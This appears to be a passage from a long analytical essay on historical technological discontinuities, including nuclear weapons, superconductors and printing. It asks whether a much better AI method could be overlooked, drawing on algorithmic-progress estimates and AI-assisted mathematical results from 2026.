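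These figures are rough. The cost of an additional bomb comes from what the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral just before take-off, and the prices of ordinary explosives exclude the other parts of a bomb. But a 7,000-year jump in power per dollar would be obvious even in data this poor, and none appears. Nuclear weapons did become cheap later, at about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent in an American plan from 2013.

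Power per dollar may also be the wrong measure. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano estimates that the wartime bombs, including their development, cost about as much per person killed as firebombing, and that by 1950 they were about ten times cheaper. One commenter replied that generals care about how quickly they can destroy a target, and that a single aircraft with an atomic bomb could do what had previously taken a whole campaign. Others doubted that the slow bombers of the 1940s would have got through Soviet defences. The military advantage arrived in 1945 or several years later, depending on who is right.

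Even Christiano thinks nuclear weapons were an exceptionally strong case for a jump. There are only a few kinds of stored energy, and none between chemical and nuclear energy that engineers could have used as an intermediate step. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so a weak bomb would not have been much cheaper than a powerful one.

Research effort on nuclear weapons also jumped. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that physicists mostly came to believe an atomic bomb was possible from about 1939, and that within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on building one. The jump was therefore smaller relative to research effort than relative to time, though no amount of spending on chemical explosives could have produced the same result.

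### High-temperature superconductors

Superconductors fit the unexplored-space argument more closely, because researchers found something far better in a class of materials that few had thought worth trying. Every superconductor stops working above a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, or about −269°C. Over the next 75 years, physicists found materials, mostly metals and alloys, that worked at gradually higher temperatures. The accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin.

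In 1986 two researchers found superconductivity at about 35 kelvin in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. This was 26 years ahead of the trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. It was a surprise mainly because of the material, since ceramics are usually poor conductors. The following year, the version with yttrium in place of lanthanum reached 93 kelvin. From 1911 to 1986 the record had risen by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year, so the size of the second jump was:

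*(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years*

The new material could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. Other ceramics containing copper and oxygen, known as cuprates, soon superconducted at even higher temperatures, and the record had passed 130 kelvin by 1993.

Then progress almost stopped. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that the record for materials at normal pressure stayed at about 133 kelvin for more than 30 years. Researchers from Argonne and the University of Houston have now raised it to about 150 kelvin by squeezing another cuprate very hard and releasing the pressure quickly. That increase of 17 kelvin in just over three decades averages about half a kelvin a year, close to the rate before 1986. Some materials superconduct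 at much higher temperatures, but only under very high pressure.

So researchers found several large improvements in quick succession in a new region of the space, then ran out of easy ones. The discovery also had less effect on the world than a 140-year jump might suggest. Most superconductors still need elaborate cooling, and they are used mainly in specialised equipment such as MRI scanners and particle accelerators.

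This jump and the bomb each followed a major discovery in basic science. Grace looked at a list of twentieth-century discoveries and guessed that about 70 were similarly important. Many of them, such as a better understanding of pulsars, didn't let anyone do anything new, and AI Impacts didn't check every technology the others might have affected. Still, the list is a reason not to expect a jump after every major discovery.

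### A less selective list

Sempere based his objection to Shah's 5% on a sample of technologies that weren't selected for having jumps. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He called 12 of the jumps big, a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies.

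The 12 include aviation, radar, aluminium and nuclear technology. Among the technologies without a jump are ceramics, condoms and roller coasters.

This method avoids the fire brigade problem but depends heavily on one person's judgment. Sempere suspects that his interest in jumps made him see too many of them. Encyclopedia articles probably also make jumps look more common, because they describe a technology's history as a series of inventions and leave out most of the small improvements in between.

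Readers challenged some of the entries in the comments on the 2021 debate. One of the 12 was the MOSFET, the kind of transistor that made modern chips possible. Shah pointed out that it was slower and less reliable than the older kind at first. Another commenter cited figures from the economist William Nordhaus, in which the computing a dollar could buy grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Sempere defends the entry on the grounds that the MOSFET was much better for making transistors small, which is true but took years to matter.

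In the entry on printing, Sempere suggested that Gutenberg's press was such an advance because Europeans took a method developed for thousands of Chinese characters and applied it to a short alphabet. A commenter replied that European printers almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones. Gutenberg's main innovation was a way to cast large numbers of identical metal letters, which had no Chinese precedent, and he also benefited from cheap paper. Sempere accepted that his explanation was probably wrong.

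That correction removes the explanation for the jump, but the jump may still have happened. AI Impacts found that the number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years and began doubling every 43 years soon after the press arrived. It didn't count this as a clear jump, because its data came at intervals of 50 or 100 years and some earlier centuries had jumps about as large. Sempere thinks this standard is too strict. Shah was willing to count printing as a jump, and suspected it happened because few people had been trying to improve the copying of books.

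Shah had doubts about several other entries. Petroleum use jumped after 1850, but the use of any product rises quickly when it replaces a worse one, so the jump doesn't show that heating or lighting suddenly improved. Henry Ford produced cars far more quickly than his predecessors, but hardly anyone had worked on speeding up production before him. Wartime governments put enormous effort into radar, so someone who believes that progress is gradual per unit of effort would expect it to advance rapidly.

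In a second estimate, Sempere assumes that only a third of his 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which lowers the rate to 4 in 50, or 8%. That guess can be partly checked, because an AI Impacts researcher wrote that the group had investigated seven of the technologies Sempere considered likely to have had a big jump and had confirmed three. The same proportion of all 12 would be about five, or 10% of the list. These rates are for a jump at any time in a technology's history, which can span centuries, so the chance in a given year is far lower.

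Hindsight can also make progress look too smooth. Another commenter complained that anyone with enough archives and enough measures to choose from can make a development look continuous. A jump that specialists could have predicted may still be a complete surprise to everyone else. European shipbuilders improved their ships step by step, for example, but the ships' arrival was sudden for the Aztecs.

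### First versions are usually bad

A jump in one measure need not be useful straight away. Rick Korzekwa, another researcher at AI Impacts, noticed while studying these cases that the first version of a major new technology is almost always terrible. His examples include three of the most celebrated Atlantic crossings:

- The first ship to cross under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship.
- The first telegraph cable took most of a day to send a short message, often stopped working, and failed completely after about three weeks.
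- The first non-stop flight took the shortest sensible route and ended in a crash landing in Ireland.

The transatlantic telegraph cable sped up short messages by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, but a letter of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. Korzekwa attributes this to inventors sacrificing everything else to reach a milestone. For example, a wartime bomber could cross an ocean only if it was filled with fuel and carried no bombs.

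The atomic bomb was an exception, and Korzekwa thinks this was because its builders needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little fissile material. Under normal conditions, he argues, they would probably have started with a device that was useless in war. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that producing the material was the hardest part of the project. If so, building a weak device first would have saved little effort.

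New technologies often improve quickly after their bad start. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in under 40. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years before the laser, then every six months for over 15 years. Grace found the same pattern across all 38 measures. The rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of them, and in 14 of those at least one such change came with a jump.

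Korzekwa doesn't claim to have tested these patterns rigorously. He puts the chance that at least one of his generalisations is mostly wrong at about 50%, and he drew most of his examples from candidates for the search for jumps. Moore's law is a counterexample to the idea that new methods speed up progress, since it stayed smooth through several changes of technology. The claim about bad first versions looks the most secure. It means that people often have some time between the first demonstration of a technology and its large effects, though surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the laser's first demonstration.

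### What this means for premise 4

Premise 4, that some much better technologies are only a few steps away, was true of superconductors in 1986. The best material then known was one substitution away from one that superconducted at more than twice the temperature, and most physicists would have thought that unlikely. History therefore strongly supports the weak conclusion, that nobody can rule out a sudden large advance.

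The historical record gives little support to the strong version of the argument. AI Impacts looked at 38 measures that people had picked out as likely to contain jumps, and only two of the ten clearest cases came from a surprising discovery about nature. None of the six measures of product performance had a jump equal to a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. Sempere's list suggests that big jumps of all kinds are more common than Shah's figure of 5%, but many of the jumps on it came from heavy spending, sudden demand or a lack of earlier effort, rather than from the discovery of a valuable and unexplored technology.

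A researcher who expects a similar discovery in AI would have to think that a much better class of methods is within easy reach and that a widely shared belief keeps people from trying it, as with superconductors in 1986. Such a discovery might look like a small improvement at first. The 35-kelvin ceramic only slightly beat the record, and other laboratories then had about a year's notice of the larger improvements that followed.

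## Could a much better way of building AI have been overlooked?

Nearly all of the most capable AI systems are large language models (LLMs). Developers train them to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on this approach. Some researchers think a far better one exists, and that people have missed it much as physicists missed the superconducting ceramics before 1986.

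### The space of possible minds

In essays from 2008, long before LLMs existed, Yudkowsky described AI research as a search through a vast space. He pictured human minds as one tiny dot in the space of all possible minds. If a mind's design can take up to a trillion bits to write down, the number of possible designs has about 300 billion digits. A claim about *all* of these minds therefore has an enormous number of chances to be false, and a claim that *at least one* of them has some property has just as many chances to be true.

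He used this mainly to warn that an AI might not share human motives. It works well for that purpose because a single exception refutes a claim about all minds. It is much less useful for predicting what researchers will build, since most strings of a trillion bits don't describe a mind and nobody picks designs at random.

Yudkowsky's case for sudden progress relied more on what he called insight, which he discussed in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. One piece of abstract knowledge can make a class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. A thief who tries every setting of a six-digit lock may need a million attempts. If he discovers that the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, he needs at most 60. On this view, the number of possibilities matters less than whether somebody finds a way to avoid searching most of them.

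In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution that large improvements may be fairly easy for AI researchers to find near the human level. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. He reasoned that evolution should have taken far longer if each gain in intelligence had been much harder to find than the last. But *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that his 2008 arguments can support fast, continuous progress just as well as a sudden leap.

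AI Impacts considers a simpler version, the "one algorithm" argument. If a technology is simple, people might discover it in very few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step could be a huge advance. Intelligence might be simple, since evolution found it relatively quickly and the kinds of thinking that Go requires may be most of what other intellectual work requires. However, deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may already be the one algorithm. Further progress would then come mostly from adding computing power, which usually happens gradually.

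### A method that works like the brain

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that LLMs lack, and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. ("Foom" is slang for AI going very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent.) He expects that LLMs will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He states this as a belief and does not argue for it in the essay.

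His main evidence that something better exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million similar units, which start out nearly random and learn from experience. This one design evolved for life on the savannah, yet people have used it to invent farming, science and rockets. The instructions for growing it also fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so there is at least one powerful learning method that AI researchers haven't found.

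The amount of text that LLMs need also suggests a lot of room for improvement. A teenager has heard perhaps 100 million words, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has also learned from sight and touch, inherited whatever evolution built in, and knows far fewer facts.

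Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like system to human level would take a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would take 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips could do that in:

*2 × 10²² ÷ (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days*

Chips usually run at less than half their full speed during training, so two months is more realistic. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it.

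Byrnes also expects very little research to separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every area. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years. According to Byrnes, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points. He thinks the step to superintelligence would take at most two years, and that a single training run might be enough.

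These figures don't mean the method is close. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that it was probably 5 to 25 years away. His 30 person-years cover only the work after the new system can already do impressive things that LLMs can't, and he thinks getting that far is most of the work.

He expects this because LLMs quickly gain impressive abilities by imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would be useless for a long time, and by the time it understood as much as a person, its developers would already have solved the hard problems. They could then make it larger, speed it up and run many copies. For progress to stay gradual, something would have to hold the system near the human level for years, and Byrnes can't think what that would be.

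Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, suggested in the comments that the first versions would be inefficient. They might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match top experts, and improving on that would take a while. So somebody would have trained a weaker but very useful system on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He added that LLMs also have a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to present systems took many years of research.

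Greenblatt estimated that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human. How long that takes depends on how much it costs to train the first system. If it costs $10,000, a laboratory can spend 300 times as much, or $3 million, the following week. If it costs $1 billion, the same increase would cost $300 billion, and the developers would probably have to wait for cheaper chips or better methods. Byrnes's prediction of a sudden change therefore depends heavily on his guess about computing power.

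Commenters also disagreed about whether half-finished versions would be useful. Evolution works by small changes, so the brain was presumably built up from parts that each helped when they appeared. But engineers copying a finished design need not go through useful intermediate versions, and a copy of a modern steam engine may do nothing until the last piece is in place.

### Inventions that came late

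If a far better method exists, we might expect someone to have found it already. Byrnes concedes that people rarely discover a hugely profitable technology that others could have built many years earlier. But he gives a few exceptions: wheeled suitcases, the torpedo bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

Bernard Sadow applied for his patent on a wheeled suitcase in 1970, a year after the first Moon landing and thousands of years after the invention of the wheel. A few people had put wheels on luggage before, but it hadn't caught on. Hardly anyone was doing research on suitcases, so the delay is good evidence that people can miss a simple idea when few of them are looking. It is weaker evidence that a field with as many researchers as AI could miss one.

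Baseball is a closer match, because teams pay some players hundreds of millions of dollars and employ analysts to look for small advantages. The torpedo bat, which became famous in 2025, has its thickest part nearer to where the batter usually hits the ball. Anyone with a lathe could have made one a century ago. But it was a small improvement, and major-league hitters did about as well in 2025 as they had the year before.

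Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009, is a better example of an overlooked combination. Most of its cryptographic parts had existed for at least a decade, and all bitcoins together have at times been worth more than $2 trillion. But they were worth little at first. In May 2010 a programmer paid 10,000 of them for two pizzas.

Byrnes admits that people couldn't produce nuclear chain reactions until nuclear physics had advanced, and he suggests that AI may also depend on knowledge we don't yet have. That is quite possible, but it makes premise 4 less plausible, because a method that depends on undiscovered science isn't just a few steps away.

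He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026, 167 years after Riemann proposed it. The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, verified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). So a search can fail for generations before it succeeds. But AI researchers who want a better method don't know exactly what they are looking for, as the mathematicians did.

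High-temperature superconductors would have been a better example than any of these. Many physicists wanted such a material, and it was unusual but not complicated. They missed it because they shared a mistaken belief about where to look.

### How thoroughly have people searched?

Christiano's argument about crowded fields is a reason to doubt that a much better method has been overlooked. If a small team could build a vastly better AI in a few years, one of the many teams trying would probably have done it already.

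The strength of this argument depends on how hard the method is to find. Suppose a much better method exists and 1,000 teams have looked for it for ten years. If each team had a 1% chance of finding it each year, at least one would almost certainly have found it by now. If each had a 0.01% chance, there is a 37% chance that all of them would have failed, and if they did, there is a nearly 10% chance that one will succeed next year. A long, unsuccessful search by many teams therefore rules out an easy discovery but is compatible with an appreciable chance of a difficult one.

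The number of teams is also misleading if most of them are looking in the same place. Suppose 980 of the 1,000 teams work on LLMs and only 20 look elsewhere. Even if each of the 20 has a 1% chance a year of finding a much better approach, there is a 13% chance that all of them fail for ten years. Byrnes thinks the real situation is something like this, with researchers testing new approaches on toy models while most of the money and attention go to LLMs.

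But AI research was less concentrated in the past. Researchers spent decades on logic programs, expert systems, evolutionary methods and several kinds of neural network, though with much weaker computers than they have now. Many researchers moved to LLMs because LLMs worked better.

Hanson had a different reason for doubting that one idea could put a project far ahead. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that a mind is powerful mainly because it knows many useful things. A team with a brilliant design would still have to collect all that knowledge. Hanson has also pointed out that citations are concentrated in a few papers to about the same degree in every academic field, so big ideas don't seem to matter more in AI than in other fields.

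Byrnes would reply that a good enough learner can collect the knowledge on its own. Eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and any of them who wants to become an industrial designer can learn how. That takes a person years, but a fast AI might need days. LLMs are evidence for both sides. They depend on a vast store of human writing, as Hanson would expect, but one general method for learning from it has replaced many specialised programs.

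### Averages and thresholds

The averaging that Shah and colleagues describe would also dampen a breakthrough in one part of an AI system. Suppose the performance of an AI system is the sum of twenty equal parts, and someone makes one of them ten times as large:

*(19 + 10) ÷ 20 = 1.45*

A tenfold breakthrough raises the total by only 45%. To double the total, the part would have to become 21 times as large.

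But improvements in AI training often multiply. If one new technique halves the computing power that a training run needs and another halves it again, the run needs a quarter as much. A tenfold improvement that multiplies in this way cuts the computing power for the whole run to a tenth, however many other techniques there are. In practice, improvements seem to fall somewhere in between. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of several changes to language models separately. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to 21.7 times, but making all the changes at once gave a gain of only 7.9 times.

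The averaging argument is therefore a good reason not to expect much from a breakthrough in one component, but it is weaker against a method like Byrnes's, which would replace most components at once.

Many small steps can also lead to a sudden change if something important happens only above a certain level. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve gradually until one can reach the next island. Similarly, AI might improve in small steps from slightly worse than people at most jobs to slightly better, and suddenly become far more valuable.

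AI Impacts doubts that this happens often, because people spend more when they can see a valuable threshold ahead. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets went faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers whose guns could reach only 100 metres a second would be willing to build one that passed 500, even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much. The speed of guns would jump without a jump in value for money. People also vary in skill and do many tasks, so AI would overtake them at different times in different jobs.

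This reply works only if people know where the threshold is. Gun makers can measure the speed of a bullet, but nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it can run a company or do AI research by itself. AI could therefore cross such a threshold unexpectedly, even without a new method.

### Where AI's efficiency gains have come from

The history of algorithmic progress shows whether AI has advanced through many small improvements. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly three times more efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into a single scale of capability and estimated an efficiency gain of about six times a year for modern systems.

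MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for matching what an earlier model could do. According to one comment on the essay, this result depends mostly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods.

Algorithms seem to account for more than half of recent progress. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year and spending on it grows 2.5-fold. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they contribute about 58% of the combined growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60% or 80%. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring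 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

There is less agreement about whether these gains came from many small steps. Genewein and colleagues think they came largely from many incremental changes, rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. Gundlach and colleagues disagree. They estimate that methods improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, and that this breaks down roughly as follows:

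*352 (the Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400*

The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. This switch accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 3.7 comes from a correction in 2022, when DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has consisted of long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of architecture.

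By one estimate, the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017. If efficiency normally rises 2.83-fold a year, as in the 2024 study, that gain equals about four years of progress. But the Transformer accounts for a large part of that trend. The other improvements amount to only about 23% a year, and at that pace the same gain would have taken 21 years. The example can therefore be used to argue either that progress is gradual or that it comes in jumps.

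These figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and extrapolated to much larger ones. They also left out many newer techniques. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to account for some of these techniques and guesses that the core learning method has become about ten times as efficient since the Transformer arrived, a gain of about 30% a year.

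Patel and Han (2026) tested this differently in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Matching an earlier model's abilities, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
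| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Modern models, across many tests | About 6 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same period, from the changes they could identify | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025, data and methods together | 1.9 times |
| Byrnes | The core learning method since the Transformer | 1.3 times |

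Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The low figures leave out things that have made LLMs much more useful, such as training them to reason at length before they answer. A project called nanochat recently matched GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, for $73 instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data. So AI can progress rapidly even if the basic method improves fairly slowly.

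### Good methods can look bad at first

The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. In the smallest-scale comparison that Gundlach and colleagues describe, a modern Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, far less than their estimates for larger models. They warn that some methods may reduce performance at small scales but improve it at large ones.

Researchers could overlook a good method because it does poorly in small tests. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the Transformer in a test with 10¹⁸ operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. It would match the Transformer at 10¹⁹ operations, be 8 times as efficient at 10²² and be 64 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher who could run only the first test would probably abandon it.

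Real cases of this kind are less extreme. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours on more powerful chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) suspects that AI companies measure their progress every few months, so the gains a method makes later, as scale increases, may inflate their estimates only slightly.

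A method that looks good only at large scale might well remain undiscovered, but finding it would take a lot of computing power. The large AI companies are therefore more likely to find it than a small group with a few chips, and they would probably anticipate its success as they tested larger and larger versions, which is nearly the opposite of what Byrnes predicts.

Byrnes draws a different lesson from the small size of most algorithmic improvements. If researchers get close to an approach's limits soon after they find it, a new approach would also reach its full strength quickly. He takes this view partly from Christiano, who thought in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and non-AI software of 2017, could nearly match the AI of 2017 in three years, which is only 60 person-years of work.

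So Christiano's belief that researchers are good at finding efficient methods supports Byrnes's view of what would happen after a new approach appears, but counts against Byrnes's view that there is one to find. Byrnes makes an exception for completely new approaches and Christiano doesn't. The history of LLMs can't settle this disagreement because it covers only one approach.

### What steady progress leaves open

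If methods improve sixfold a year, the best methods of two years ago needed 36 times as much computing power as today's for the same result. Thousands of well-paid researchers had not yet found any of that improvement, which shows that a crowded field can overlook better methods. But the researchers found the improvement in pieces, many of which depended on new data or larger computers, so we can't infer that a single idea is likely to be worth a factor of 36.

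A run of small improvements is also weak evidence that no large one is coming, because even fields where very large improvements occasionally happen usually progress in small steps.

The rapid improvement of LLMs makes it harder for a new method to overtake them. Suppose a new method is ten times as efficient as today's LLMs but takes three years to develop. If LLMs keep improving sixfold a year, by then they will be 216 times as efficient as they are now, and the new method will be well behind unless it has improved too.

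When efficiency improves sixfold a year, a thousandfold gain is less than four years of progress, and a ten-year discontinuity would require a 60-million-fold gain. If Byrnes is right, his method would let thousands of small groups build superintelligence, but it might not count as even a moderate jump by this measure.

The record is least informative about a true paradigm shift. Genewein and colleagues list one as a possible route from human-level AI to superintelligence. They think the current approach could reach its limits by about 2030, although it might also continue well beyond that. Nobody can describe the next paradigm in enough detail to predict when it will arrive. The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally that anyone who could predict exactly what scientists will discover would already have discovered it.

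But we can sometimes recognise a better method early. Gundlach and colleagues used very small models to detect the Transformer's growing advantage, comparing how quickly each design improved as they made it larger. A new design that improved faster than the Transformer across several sizes would deserve attention even if it was still worse at every size. This test might not help with Byrnes's method, which he expects to seem irrelevant until it is nearly finished.

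## What changes when AI does the searching?

If good designs are rare, a sudden rise in the number of trials can bring a sudden improvement, even though the range of possible designs hasn't changed. This is the best reason to think the present differs from the past, because AI systems now do a good deal of research. In 2026 they solved many old problems in mathematics, which showed some of what people had overlooked.

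### Short steps and long chains

In 1939 the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Roughly, Keller conjectured that if a certain quantity calculated from a map's rates of change is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo that map. In July 2026 Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample. It was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.

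Anyone can check the map with algebra, by calculating the quantity and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Nobody could have found the map by trying every string of that length in turn, because an alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 10³¹⁹ of them. But the map shows that mathematicians can miss something very short for 87 years.

Another short step concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the points in a certain infinite set all lie on one line. Before Alpöge's proof, mathematicians had shown this for at least 41.6% of the points. An unreleased version of Claude then raised the figure to 67.2%, mainly by combining a paper from 2000 with newer work, according to Anthropic. The work took two sessions and 31 million tokens (words and parts of words) of output, about as much text as 250 novels.

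The earlier record had passed one third in 1974 and reached 41.6% by 2020, a gain of about 0.18 points a year. By AI Impacts' method, the size of the jump was:

*(67.2 − 41.6) ÷ 0.18 − 6 ≈ 136 years*

That is a large discontinuity in a measure that capable people had been trying to improve for decades. But they hadn't overlooked this particular combination for long, because some of the papers it drew on were only a few years old.

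The invariant subspace problem is harder to classify. When a globe spins, nearly every point on it moves, but the axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation keeps at least one line in place. The problem is whether something similar holds in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space that physicists use in quantum mechanics.

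In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Several leading experts had been trying to prove that it was yes. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced such a proof in 2013 and withdrew it after a gap was found. Per Enflo, who had found counterexamples in a more general kind of space in the 1980s, claimed another proof in 2023 that the answer was yes. So this search, like the one for better superconductors, may have been held back by a mistaken belief about where to look.

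The five-page result took at least two steps, and the last was short because OpenAI had just supplied a new component. In October, OpenAI had obtained a result on an easier version of the problem. Claude read a construction from that result on 5 November, while working on the harder problem, and had the full counterexample nine days later. The counterexample links copies of one building block, whereas OpenAI had kept its blocks separate.

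Competitors can also take the same step at about the same time. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs' techniques look similar. OpenAI may have had its proof for a while and released it only because Anthropic had released one. Still, neither company seems to have been far ahead, as Christiano would expect of a crowded field.

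Other results took much longer chains of work. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts Alpöge's proof at 17.4 million lines of computer-checked Lean code. The invariant subspace proof has only 3,753 lines. But the problem required less work than 17.4 million lines would suggest. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirms a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later.

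*Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026) describes a similar case. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuted a conjecture about networks with very little human help, but its argument was complicated. The researchers then worked out the main insights and wrote a short, simple proof. So a short proof isn't always evidence that people missed a short step, because they may have needed the longer proof to find it.

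### A famous problem with little to gain

Suppose a company wants to connect every town in a region by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects them all is a minimum spanning tree. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) gives a method for finding this tree in a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links. No method can do fundamentally better, because every method has to look at each link at least once.

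The problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it. Khanna and his co-authors write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

This success will hardly make any computer faster. The best earlier method needed more steps by a factor that grows extraordinarily slowly. That factor is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist, according to Cristian's *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* A method that makes random choices already took linear time on average.

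In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they could prove was as fast as any possible one, up to a constant factor, but they couldn't work out how fast that was. The new result implies that their method takes linear time too. A linear-time method had therefore been in print for 24 years, and only the proof that it was linear was missing. A famous problem can remain unsolved even when the best known method leaves little room for improvement.

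### More searching with an old technique

The latest records for elliptic curves apparently came from more searching rather than a new idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank is the number of independent fractional solutions it has. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Checking a record is easy, because a computer only has to confirm that 32 particular solutions are independent.

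The record rose only from 28 to 29 between 2006 and 2024. At that pace, a gain of three equals 54 years of progress, or about 52 after subtracting the two years since 2024. But the record rose from 24 to 28 between 2000 and 2006, and at that pace the same gain would take four and a half years. This is roughly what we would expect if searchers suddenly put more effort into a region they already knew.

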